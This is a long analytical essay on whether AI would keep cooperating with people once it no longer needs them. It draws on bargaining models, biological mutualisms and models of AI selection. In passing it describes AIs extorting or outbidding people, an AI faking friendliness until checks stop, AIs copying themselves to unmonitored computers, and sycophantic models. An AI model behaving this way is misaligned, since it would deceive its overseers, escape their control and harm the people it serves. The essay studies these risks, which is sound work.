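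*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair for the transition, because the economy that pays for chips and data centers might suffer if people became too poor to buy things or stopped trusting their governments. But a weaker economy would slow AI down only while AI still needed a human economy.

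In a 2024 comment on a different paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from a world where people cannot afford food or land, but they regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss. By Mohseni's baseline, the comfortable version would be an improvement unless people also valued being in control.

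### Assumptions behind the model

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI's independence grows with its capability. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about chip factories and robots shows how uncertain this is. An AI could be excellent at research for decades and still need people to mine quartz. New jobs for people might also keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent.

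In that case, the model supports the complementarity argument more than its conclusion suggests, because even a small remaining need for people could be enough for a deal that benefits both sides. If AI made people's resources 100 times as productive, people would need only 1 per cent of them to match their old standard of living. If they also needed no more than this to stay productive, such a deal would be possible until the AI was 99 per cent independent.

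People could still stop getting good deals much earlier if AI gains bargaining power. Mohseni traces one possible path on which AI becomes more capable, more independent and a tougher bargainer. On this path, a good deal is possible until independence reaches 67 per cent, but people stop getting one at about 34 per cent. The 34 per cent figure depends on how fast bargaining power rises, which no one has measured, so it is not a forecast.

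The model also fixes the total amount of resources, so whatever people have, the AI lacks. Technology can make each acre more productive but cannot add acres. A real AI might open mines in places people could never reach and so have less reason to fight over people's farmland. But Earth's land and sunlight are limited, and an AI with insatiable goals would want those too.

Most of the results treat humanity as one party and AI as another. Mohseni partly relaxes this assumption by considering competing AIs, rival groups of people, and selection among different versions of AI. But the result about halting development still assumes people can act together. If one country halted and another did not, the first would give up the benefits of AI without preventing the loss of leverage.

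### If people become cheap to keep

One reply is that AI could make the world so rich that looking after people would cost almost nothing. Mohseni agrees that the cost would be small, but points out that an AI that does not care about people would still have no reason to pay it. Yudkowsky made the same point by noting that a billionaire won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Growth makes a big difference if the AI cares about people at all. At a capability of 100, the required alignment weight was 0.99 when resources were four times as productive for people as before, but it would be only 0.73 if they were 100 times as productive. If human productivity then kept pace with the AI's capability, the requirement would stay at 0.73 instead of approaching perfect alignment.

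The objection is a good argument against the claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned, but it does not remove the need for alignment. Its success depends on whether the amount of resources people need falls as fast as the AI finds new uses for those resources. That amount cannot fall to zero, because human bodies need energy however good the technology is.

### If AI leaves people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to. He compares people with today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people might have a reason to fight them.

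He recognises that people also destroy wild animals that are not in conflict with them, for example by clearing forests. But he thinks people would be safer than animals because they can negotiate and might keep up with AI by enhancing their abilities. He suggests that AIs could adopt rules against harming weaker parties, since each AI may one day be weaker than its successors.

Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. The two would live in peace, but this would not be mutualism because neither would need the other. That peace would end if the AI wanted people's land or energy. The AI could get these without attacking anyone, by outbidding people until they could not afford enough food.

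The history of hunter-gatherers supports this worry. They once lived across most of the habitable world, but farmers and states took nearly all of their land, mainly to use it themselves. The hunter-gatherers' lack of power over governments did not protect them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, objects that a negotiated peace could amount to extortion. AIs could work together and demand payment for not attacking, and both sides might prefer this to war. As AIs grew stronger, they would have less to fear from war, so they could demand more until people had nothing left.

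Barnett answers that even then people would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement, but admits he has not fully defended this claim. In the earlier example from Mohseni's model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power gave people only a tenth of the resources. People would still have been better off if AI had made those resources more than ten times as productive as before. But the AI left them that tenth only because it needed them, so growth alone could not guarantee a comfortable retirement.

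Mohseni adds that people may value being able to correct an AI as well as consumption. If so, they may need it to be somewhat aligned even if its goals are modest and it is willing to provide for them. More effective corrections would be more likely to interfere with the AI's goals, so it would have to care more about people to accept them.

### If the law protects people

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that shared law matters more than shared values. In *Prefer law to values* (Hanson, 2009), he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would not care much whether the inhabitants shared their opinions, but they would want cheap goods and safety from theft. He expects people to be in a similar position when robots become far more capable than humans. People would have few skills to sell, but could live comfortably on income from their property as long as robots respected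 it.

His reason for thinking they might is that AIs with different goals would need rules to keep peace among themselves, and the same rules could protect people. An AI that wanted to seize human property would then have to weigh the gain against the risk of weakening a law that protected its own. This differs from Salib and Goldstein's proposal because the AIs would respect people's property after they no longer needed human work.

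The protection would be strongest if human property were hard to separate from the AIs' own, for instance if people and AIs held shares in the same companies. But people have often applied one rule to themselves and another to outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced contracts with each other while taking land from Indigenous peoples. AIs could presumably tell which property belonged to humans and change the law for that property alone.

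Byrnes worries about who would enforce the rules. He thinks most people obey social rules because they want to fit in, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers and judges. If AIs lacked this motive, only force would keep them honest, and the AIs in charge of enforcement might join in breaking the rules. Barnett thinks people mostly behave well because cheating rarely benefits them, and that AIs could learn this too. But cheating rarely benefits people partly because others will go to some trouble to punish it.

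Mohseni concludes that the law would work only while AI would lose enough by breaking it. Once people lost their leverage, either another AI that cared about them would have to enforce the law, or the AI would need a built-in limit that made it obey. Both would be forms of alignment. A commenter on Hanson's post had already made this connection, arguing that if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we can presumably give them other good values too.

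### If AI remains a tool

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that AI systems would be "subservient to us" however clever they became. He said people would set the systems' goals and would have no reason to give them a drive to dominate, since nobody would want to buy an AI that had one. He thinks humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are not social, lack it. If somebody built a dangerous AI, he expects better people to use smarter AI to stop it.

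LeCun is right that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to rule. But an AI in Mohseni's model needs only a goal for which human land or energy would be useful. LeCun also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want, but Mohseni cites several experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers had not intended.

If AI does remain a tool, however, the alignment weight in the model becomes how much the people who control it care about everyone else. These people may well be easier to live with than an AI with insatiable goals, since most people care about somebody and can use only so many resources. But AI could free them from needing other people's labour, taxes or military service, and everyone else would then have to rely on the controllers' kindness or on laws that they themselves could not change.

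## What do partnerships between unequal species show?

Mohseni's model describes what could happen once AI stopped depending on people, but nobody has observed this. Species, however, have many times come to depend on one another and later stopped. Some of these partners differ enormously in size and ability, and a few of the partnerships involve humans.

### Birds that find honey

In parts of Africa, a small bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. The bird is good at finding nests but can rarely reach the wax inside, which it eats. People can open the nests with axes and subdue the bees with smoke, but they find the nests hard to spot. Claire Spottiswoode, an evolutionary biologist, described the partnership to Smithsonian Magazine as "an exchange of information for skills". It may be hundreds of thousands of years old, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife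 cooperation*.

Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a trill and a grunt, "brrr-hm". Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds come to this call in particular or to any sign of people. According to Gizmodo, Spottiswoode walked with two hunters for 15 minutes at a time and played a sound every seven seconds, either the hunters' call or another human or animal sound of similar loudness.

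The chance that a bird would guide them rose from about 33 per cent with the other sounds to 66 per cent with the call, and the chance that they would find a nest this way rose from 17 to 54 per cent. The call apparently does more than attract a bird, because guided walks led to a nest about half the time with the other sounds and about four times in five with the call.

In 2023 Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood reported that honeyguides in Mozambique and Tanzania respond more to the local hunters' call than to the call from the other country. This fits Grace's view that trade depends on communication, since the birds and the hunters share no language beyond a few sounds.

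The bird cannot bargain over its share, though. Yao hunters leave wax for it, partly because they believe that a bird that gets none will lead them to fewer nests or to a dangerous animal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) found that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as a punishment. Wood and colleagues had earlier found that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often hide, bury or burn the leftover comb so that the bird stays hungry and guides them again. *Guides and cheats* describes other honeyguides that arrive after the hunters have gone and eat the wax from a nest that another bird led the hunters to.

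Spottiswoode has said that the partnership between people and honeyguides has already disappeared from many parts of Africa. People who can buy sugar or keep bees in hives have less reason to follow a bird. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey hunters and beekeepers. They found that following honeyguides is still common there, but mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle, which makes it something like Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs.

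When people stop following a honeyguide, it loses most of its wax and goes back to eating insects. Barnett hopes for a similarly harmless end if AI stops needing us. But the bird comes to little harm only because people who no longer want honey also have no use for its insects. If people turn its woodland into a maize field, the honeyguide may end up worse off than if it had never met them.

### Markets without money

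Supply and demand can shape a partnership even if neither partner understands them. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, illustrate this with two imaginary animals. A snake guards its eggs in a desert nest, where they tend to overheat. A bird can lay its own eggs there, safe from egg thieves, and if it has a long tail it will also shade the snake's eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can raise the equivalent of six young in the nest, but one fewer if it has a short tail and three fewer if it has a long one.

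If only one bird turns up, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail length, because four surviving eggs are better than two, so evolution favours short tails. If two birds compete for the nest, the snake can choose. Two short-tailed birds would each have an even chance and raise two young on average (half of six, minus one). But a long-tailed bird always beats a short-tailed rival and raises three, so long tails spread. Once both birds have long tails, their average gain is zero (half of six, minus three). They are then in the same position as the two towns that undercut each other to sell electricity to an AI.

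Real fish respond to competition too. Cleaner wrasses eat parasites off other fish, called clients. Some clients visit several cleaners and leave if one ignores them, while others live near a single cleaner and have to wait. *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* describes a test in which plates of food imitated the two kinds of client. The cleaners soon learned to feed first from the plates that would otherwise have been taken away.

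Noë and Hammerstein assume that neither side can take what it wants by force, and they say a market cannot work otherwise. Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema made a similar assumption in a theory they proposed in 1998 to explain why plants trade with fungi. Most land plants have fungi in their roots. The plant makes sugar from sunlight, and the fungus collects phosphorus and other minerals with threads much finer than a root. According to Science News (1998), Schwartz and Hoeksema proposed that a species even slightly better at getting one resource than another will often do best to specialise in it and trade for the other.

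This is Ricardo's theory applied to sugar and phosphorus instead of cloth and wine. *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* also applies it to microbes. *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models*, a follow-up to the 1998 work, adds that the gain from trade also depends on how much of each resource the partners need. A plant in rich soil may gain very little from a fungus, even one that is very good at finding phosphorus.

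### Becoming dependent

Trade can also create the limits that make partners need each other. In the model from *A biological market analysis of the plant-mycorrhizal symbiosis*, whenever evolution favours trade, at least one partner stops getting one of the resources on its own.

Hammerstein and Noë (2016) explain in *Biological trade and markets* that something like this probably happened to bullhorn acacias and the ants that defend them. The trees house the ants in hollow thorns and feed them nectar with almost no sucrose, so most other ants ignore it. The resident ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose, and the trees' leaves lack the bitter chemicals that protect other acacias. Each would do badly without the other, so neither gains much by exploiting its partner.

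People and AI might also grow more dependent on each other, but probably not equally. Doctors and programmers who leave their work to AI could lose their skills within a generation, whereas AI companies will presumably keep giving their systems new abilities. People would then be like an acacia that has lost its poison and needs ants to defend it, while AI would be like an ant that can eat anything and no longer needs the acacia for food.

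One partner can also gain by making the other dependent. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which a species can get better terms by making it harder for its partner to obtain a resource directly. This can keep cooperation going where it would otherwise collapse, and the restricted partner may end up better or worse off. The Hadza do something similar when they burn wax that a honeyguide could have eaten.

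Hammerstein and Noë describe what they call an extreme case of forced trade. The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* enters a fish's mouth, destroys its tongue and attaches itself to the stump, where it feeds from the fish and works as a replacement tongue. Once the tongue has gone, the fish does better with the crustacean than without it. But like the shopkeeper who accepts the supermarket's £75, the fish is still worse off than before the crustacean arrived.

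### What stops partners from cheating?

In biology, a cheat is a partner that takes what the other provides and gives little or nothing back. People can take cheats to court, but Hammerstein and Noë point out that other species cannot. Trade between other species therefore lasts only if each partner does better by continuing to contribute. Organisms can guard against cheats by choosing good partners or imposing sanctions on bad ones. Mohseni notes that both safeguards require leverage, because a partner that needs nothing from the other isn't harmed when the other withdraws.

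Soybeans provide some of the best evidence that sanctions work. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, which are small lumps on the plant's roots. They convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. Since several strains usually live on one plant, a strain that converted none could live off a plant that the others kept healthy. Without some safeguard, such strains should take over.

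In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether the plant prevents this. Strains that naturally supply little nitrogen may differ from good ones in other ways, so the researchers used a good strain and cut its output by replacing the nitrogen in the air around the roots with argon. They estimated that this would reduce output to about 1 per cent of normal. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules this way, and left other bacteria in ordinary air for comparison.

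Stopping the bacteria from providing nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about half. Within two days, the walls of their nodules had become less permeable to oxygen, and there was less of it inside. The plant controls this permeability, so a reduced oxygen supply may well be the sanction. The bacteria's own lack of nitrogen probably doesn't explain their lower reproduction, because even 1 per cent of the normal output would have let them quadruple their numbers during the ten-day test on single nodules. Ford Denison, one of the researchers, says in UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria* that the mechanism helps explain why such an old partnership has not broken down.

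Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) later found a similar response in a relative of alfalfa. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, they report that the plant shuts down the nodule's cooperative functions and activates its defences against the bacteria.

But sanctions have not eliminated cheats. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that some cheats share a nodule with better strains, so the plant cannot punish one without punishing the other. Cheats might also change the plant's chemistry so that they thrive regardless of what they provide. A company that retires AI models for harming users faces a comparable problem if it cannot tell which model did the harm, or if a model has found a way to score well without being useful.

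Partners also have less to gain from cheating if they reproduce together. Aphids feed on plant sap, and bacteria called *Buchnera* inside them make essential nutrients that the sap lacks. A mother aphid passes the bacteria to her young, so bacteria that stop her from breeding are not passed on either.

Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox tested how shared reproduction affects jellyfish and the algae that live inside them. They passed some algae only from parent to offspring and let others spread between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that could spread became more harmful to the jellyfish, which grew less. But a partner that shares reproduction can still be replaced. Some aphids have lost their *Buchnera* bacteria and have a yeast-like fungus instead.

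People and AI do not reproduce together. A company can copy an AI whether or not the AI's users survive or have children. Owning shares in the same companies could partly substitute for shared reproduction, since both people and AI would lose if the companies failed.

### Can the slower partner get the larger share?

Preventing cheating keeps a partnership going, but it does not determine who gains more from it. In contests such as those between parasites and hosts, a species usually benefits from evolving quickly, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in mutualism the slower-evolving species is likely to gain the larger share. This seems to favor people, since AI changes much faster than we do.

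Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model. Each member of a species is either generous or selfish, and members of the two species meet in pairs. In the original version, the payoffs are:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish if more than two-thirds of the other species is generous, and by being generous if fewer are. Eventually one species becomes entirely generous and gets 1, while the other becomes entirely selfish and gets 2.

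Suppose that 40 per cent of each species is generous at first. Generous members do better than selfish ones in both species, so generosity spreads, and it spreads more quickly in the species that evolves faster. Once more than two-thirds of that species is generous, selfish members do better in the slower species, which ends up with the payoff of 2. If 80 per cent of each species is generous at first, selfish members do better in both. The faster species becomes selfish first, and the slower one gets only 1.

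If every mixture is equally likely, both species start below two-thirds in four cases out of nine, and both start above it in one. In the other four, speed makes no difference and each species gets the larger share half the time. A species that evolved extremely slowly compared with its partner would therefore get the larger share in about six cases out of nine.

O'Connor (2017), in *The cultural Red King effect*, explains the advantage with the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, slow evolution has much the same effect. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, reach a similar conclusion with a different game, in which the fast-evolving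 species becomes highly cooperative and the slow-evolving one gives little in return.

Which species has the advantage depends on the details of the game. When Gokhale and Traulsen have 20 individuals interact at once instead of two, selfishness becomes the better strategy as soon as about 6 per cent of the other species is generous. The faster-evolving species then has the advantage from nearly all starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) find in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that rewards for cooperation, or unequal numbers of partners, can also shift the advantage from one species to the other.

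An even bigger problem with applying the model to people and AI is that both species in the model get nothing if neither is generous. Suppose instead that the faster partner is an AI that can get 1.2 without any cooperation. It then does better by being selfish whatever people do, getting 2 rather than 1.5 if they are generous and 1.2 rather than 1 if they are selfish. People still get nothing unless one side is generous, so they have to be generous, and evolving slowly no longer helps them.

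Speed in these models means how fast a group adjusts to its partner, not how fast its technology improves. O'Connor applies the idea to human minorities. Members of a minority deal with the majority constantly, while members of the majority rarely meet members of the minority, so the minority learns to accommodate sooner and tends to get less. If AIs came to deal mostly with one another, people could be in the minority's position no matter how quickly AI was improving.

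### How often do partnerships end?

Sachs and the biologist Ellen Simms looked for failed partnerships in the evolutionary family trees of species whose ancestors had been mutualists. In a 2006 review, they described three ways a mutualism can end: the partners die out, one becomes a parasite, or one goes back to living alone. Most theory was about partners becoming parasites, but Sachs and Simms found that this seldom happened, whereas partners in many different groups had gone back to living alone.

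Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown. She thought theory had made biologists expect too much cheating, and that few studies had shown cheats doing better than honest partners. This is a fair criticism of any argument that assumes partners will exploit each other whenever they can. Still, researchers have not ruled out cheating as a cause of some breakdowns. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) raises the possibility that bacteria that fixed little nitrogen helped end the partnership in some relatives of today's peas and beans.

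A 2018 study by Gijsbert Werner, Kiers and colleagues partly supports both sides. Using the family tree of seed plants, they identified about 25 separate cases in which plants had lost the most common kind of root fungus. That is very few for a partnership that is more than 400 million years old and that most land plants still have. But the losses lasted only where the plants had another way to get minerals. Pines, for example, have a different kind of fungus in their roots, while other plants grow dense clusters of fine roots or trap insects.

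Frederickson's argument is therefore more reassuring about partners cheating than about partners being replaced. A plant with another source of phosphorus can end its partnership with a fungus that has not cheated. Likewise, honest work would not protect people from replacement if robots could do it at a lower cost.

Farm fertiliser has a similar effect on legumes, the plant family that includes soybeans and clover. *Probing Biological Nitrogen Fixation in Legumes Using Raman Spectroscopy* explains that when the soil contains enough nitrogen, the plants stop giving bacteria sugar in exchange for it. Even where the partnership survives, the bacteria can become less useful to the plant. In 2015 Dylan Weese, Jennifer Lau and colleagues studied plots that other researchers had fertilised for 22 years. Clover grown with bacteria from these plots was 17 to 30 per cent smaller than clover grown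 with bacteria from unfertilised ones.

### Mitochondria

Some very unequal partners have stayed together for well over a billion years. Almost all animal, plant and fungal cells contain mitochondria, which release energy from food and descend from bacteria that began to live inside another cell. Since then, they have lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left but need more than 1,000 different proteins, and nearly all the instructions for these are in the nucleus.

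Mohseni points out that this put the host in control. Mitochondria can no longer live outside the cell and have little scope to multiply at its expense. The partnership is stable partly because the mitochondria have almost no independence left. If people's place beside AI were secure for the same reason, people would have handed over nearly every decision about their own lives to AI.

A species can lose even its mitochondria. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska, Vladimír Hampl and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. A gut contains little oxygen, so mitochondria are not much use there for releasing energy, and the organism gets its energy another way.

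Many other organisms that live without oxygen have kept shrunken mitochondria, apparently because these still help make iron-sulphur clusters, which are parts of several essential proteins. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* picked up bacterial genes that let them make the clusters elsewhere in the cell. Their mitochondria were then no longer essential, and disappeared.

This case shows that one remaining job can preserve a partner that has lost all its others, and that the partner has little protection when something else can do that job. Biologists know of very few organisms like this, so the case doesn't show that such partnerships usually end. The technicians in Cotra and Lee's chip factories could be in the same position as that partner.

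### Life on human terms

People have far more control over domestic animals than over honeyguides. Mohseni cites the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Domestication is probably the closest comparison if AI became much more capable than people but still had some use for them.

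Domestication has greatly increased the numbers of some animals. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627. The world now has about 1.5 billion cattle and more than 20 billion chickens. But farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old, though the birds could live for years.

Biologists judge whether a species benefits by how well it survives and reproduces, whereas Mohseni asks how well off people are. By the biologists' standard, chickens have benefited enormously from people. So it is risky to take comfort in how common mutualism is in nature, because a partner can have billions of descendants that live badly.

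Domestic animals can also lose the ability to leave. The domestic silk moth can't fly, and it depends on people to feed its caterpillars and bring the adults together to mate. If people stopped looking after silk moths, they would do far worse than their wild ancestors. Being useful doesn't give domestic animals much security either, since people can replace them, as they replaced working horses with tractors.

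Pets generally live much better. A dog that doesn't guard or herd may still get food, medical treatment and a place on the sofa because its owner is fond of it. In Mohseni's terms, this relationship depends on care rather than exchange, so it supports Hinton's view more than Butler's.

### Partners that can plan

Unlike the acacias that became dependent on ants by losing their poison, people can foresee this kind of dependence and try to prevent it. They can go on training doctors and keep power stations that work without AI. They can also agree on rules while AI companies still need their labour and consent, whereas no wild species negotiates the terms of a partnership before it becomes dependent.

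Unlike soybeans, people also build their partner. At present, AI developers are more like animal breeders, since they decide which systems to copy and which to discard. Breeders can change an animal's behaviour quite quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding the tamest silver foxes in each generation. By the sixth generation, some wagged their tails and whimpered for attention.

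If selection worked as well on AI, developers could produce systems that treated people well even without needing them. But a fox does not know that the breeder keeps only tame animals, and the bacteria that soybeans impose sanctions on cannot recognise an experiment. An AI might know what its developers were looking for and act friendly until they stopped checking, much as Mohseni's capable AI may hide its abilities.

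Another reason for caution about the long histories of natural partnerships is that alternatives can arise much faster in technology than in evolution. Plants abandoned their fungi only about 25 times in hundreds of millions of years, but they depended on mutations to give them an alternative. Robotics companies are actively looking for alternatives to human labour and can copy a successful design immediately. The plants' record is therefore better evidence of what ends a partnership than of how long one between people and AI would last.

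## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help people?

Soybeans and their bacteria cooperate without knowing it, because the ones that cooperated left more descendants. Similarly, if people make more copies of the AI systems that help them, helpfulness could spread even if no AI cares about people. When machines compete with one another, the dependence on people that Butler expected to make them kind will do so only if kind machines do better than unkind ones.

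### Do AI systems evolve?

Natural selection requires copying, differences that the copies inherit, and competition. AI has all of these in some form, and none of them requires an AI to want descendants. A company runs many copies of a model and builds its successor with much of the same data, code and methods. Training produces variants, and rival models compete for chips, money and users. Lo and Zhao treat systems that share a training recipe as one family, and a cycle of training and deployment as one generation. If a cycle takes between three months and a year, 25 to 120 generations of AI pass in one human generation.

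AI could also evolve in ways that animals can't. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a future AI could pass on abilities it had acquired and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that AI might take useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated species.

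Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people will have less control than they expect over which AI systems spread. People build the systems, but competition affects which ones they copy or abandon, and he thinks it will favour selfish ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), argue that AI development is more like breeding than natural selection. They accept that it meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but the more that intelligent people direct it, the less it resembles the process that made wild animals selfish. Belyaev produced tame foxes through selective breeding, and if customers want obedient AI, even ruthless competition between companies may produce it.

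In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection could make a machine dangerous. He calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. He is more sceptical that intelligence alone would give an AI a drive to survive. He and Hendrycks therefore disagree mostly about who does the selecting.

The answer could change if AIs began to reproduce outside human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs reproduce and compete in an open environment. They want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Boudry and Friederich's objection is convincing while developers have that control, but it hardly applies to an AI that can pay for its own computing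 or copy itself to unmonitored computers.

### Benefits that everyone shares

Lo and Zhao ask what competition would favour if it did shape AI. In their model, an AI can use its resources to multiply, or spend some of them on a service to people, such as improving public health. "Help" here means only this behaviour, whatever the AI's goals are. A family of AIs that always helps loses a fraction *c* of its growth.

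Help that makes everyone richer doesn't make up for the helper's lost growth. Suppose one AI family always helps, which cuts its size by 10 per cent in each generation, and human society becomes so prosperous that every AI family would otherwise grow by half in each generation. The helpful family multiplies by 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) and a rival that never helps multiplies by 1.5. If they start at the same size, the helpful family will be only 12 per cent as large as its rival after 20 generations. A bigger benefit to society wouldn't change this, because it would speed up both families' growth equally.

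The helpful family needs a benefit that its rival doesn't get. In the model, people provide one after disasters, when they try to restore the copies that had helped them. Each generation has a probability *p* of a shared failure, such as a fault in the software that every copy uses or a collapse in the energy supply. Copies that nobody restores are lost, so families that happen to help people are more likely to survive. The AIs don't have to plan ahead for this, as an AI would if it kept people as insurance against solar storms.

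### How much help does competition favour?

Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations (*p* = 0.02) and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent (*c* = 0.10). Suppose also that people restore every copy that helped and no others, the AIs can't repair themselves, and people offer no other reward. The table shows five families over 100 generations with two failures. It compares each with an imaginary family that helps without slowing its growth and loses nothing in the failures.

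| Share of the time spent helping | Relative size after 98 normal generations | Relative size after the two failures as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.37% |
| 20% | 14% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 0.66% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The family that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, when it disappears. The family that always helps loses no members, but it grows so slowly that it ends up less than a hundredth the size of the family that helps 20 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent family gives up 2 per cent of its growth (a fifth of 10 per cent) to insure against a 2 per cent risk. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, competition favours helping *p*/*c* of the time, up to 100 per cent.

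People will also make mistakes. Let *s* be their accuracy, so that they restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people provide. The favoured share is then

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The part after the minus sign grows when people restore unhelpful copies by mistake, and when AIs can manage without people.

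| People's accuracy | AI's self-repair, compared with what people provide | Share of the time spent helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85.5% or less | None | 0 |
| 100% | About 20% or more | 0 |

An AI could therefore get most of its protection from people and still have no competitive reason to help them. In the last row, people can restore about five times as much as the AI can, but the extra protection isn't worth what it takes to earn it.

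Everyday rewards could have a much larger effect than restoration. If people are 95 per cent accurate, a bonus worth about 11 per cent of normal growth offsets what an AI system gives up by helping. Competition then favours helping all the time, however rare disasters are. This is the most hopeful part of the model, because companies already give more computing power to AI systems that attract customers.

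But customers may choose AI systems they like over those that help them most. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users protested so strongly that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The protests show that these users liked GPT-4o, but not that it was better for them.

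### How the incentive to help disappears

An AI family could invest in its own repairs instead of relying on people. In the worked case with 95 per cent accuracy, a family gains an extra 9 per cent of the restoration that people can provide for each 1 per cent of growth it spends on helping them. If spending the same amount on spare data centres would restore more than that, competition favours the data centres. The family's spending on people then drops straight to zero, though it still spends up to 2 per cent of its growth on protection.

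Self-repair can also become more important without improving. Suppose people can restore a fixed number of copies, and the AI can provide 2 per cent as much restoration for itself. If the AI population grows tenfold, each copy gets a tenth as much human help, and self-repair rises to 20 per cent of the human contribution. Even with perfect targeting, the AI then has almost no incentive to help people.

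This loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the AI population until human help matters again. Some repairs also don't become scarce as AI spreads, because engineers can fix any number of copies with one software patch.

People might also stop checking which systems helped them. A soybean plant benefits directly when it cuts off bacteria that provide no nitrogen, but a person who spends an evening evaluating AI systems makes AI slightly better for everybody, including people who did nothing, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. If evaluators are 95 per cent accurate and everyone else restores systems at random, about 79 per cent of people have to be evaluators before competition favours any help.

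In the model, evaluating dies out if everyone shares its benefits equally. It can survive if evaluators get enough extra benefit and enough people already evaluate. Lo and Zhao treat evaluating as an inherited trait that becomes more or less common as people have children, which makes the problem look harder than it probably is. A government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, as it does for restaurants, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions. The problem could return between countries, though, since each would benefit from AI inspections that another paid for.

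### Is some help enough?

A family of AIs that helps people 20 per cent of the time spends the other 80 per cent on self-directed activity, which Lo and Zhao assume harms people. They also assume that AI affects people more as it becomes more abundant. If an hour of help does as much good as an hour of self-directed activity does harm, AI has to help at least half the time to avoid harming people overall. Helping 20 per cent of the time is enough only if an hour of help does at least four times as much good as an hour of self-directed activity does harm. At 15 per cent, it has to do almost six times as much good.

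The requirement is less strict if AI's effect on people has a limit, because human population growth can then offset some of the harm. Without a limit, in the model, an AI population that grows faster than the human population and helps too little eventually drives people to extinction, even though competition still favours some help.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of settings in which AI couldn't repair itself. Competition favoured as much help as people need in only 2.4 per cent of them. With a bonus for helpful systems equal to 20 per cent of normal growth, the share was 36 per cent. It was 99.7 per cent when Lo and Zhao removed the bonus but made failures more frequent and judgements more accurate, and reduced both the resources needed to help and the amount of help people need. They chose the ranges of settings for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities.

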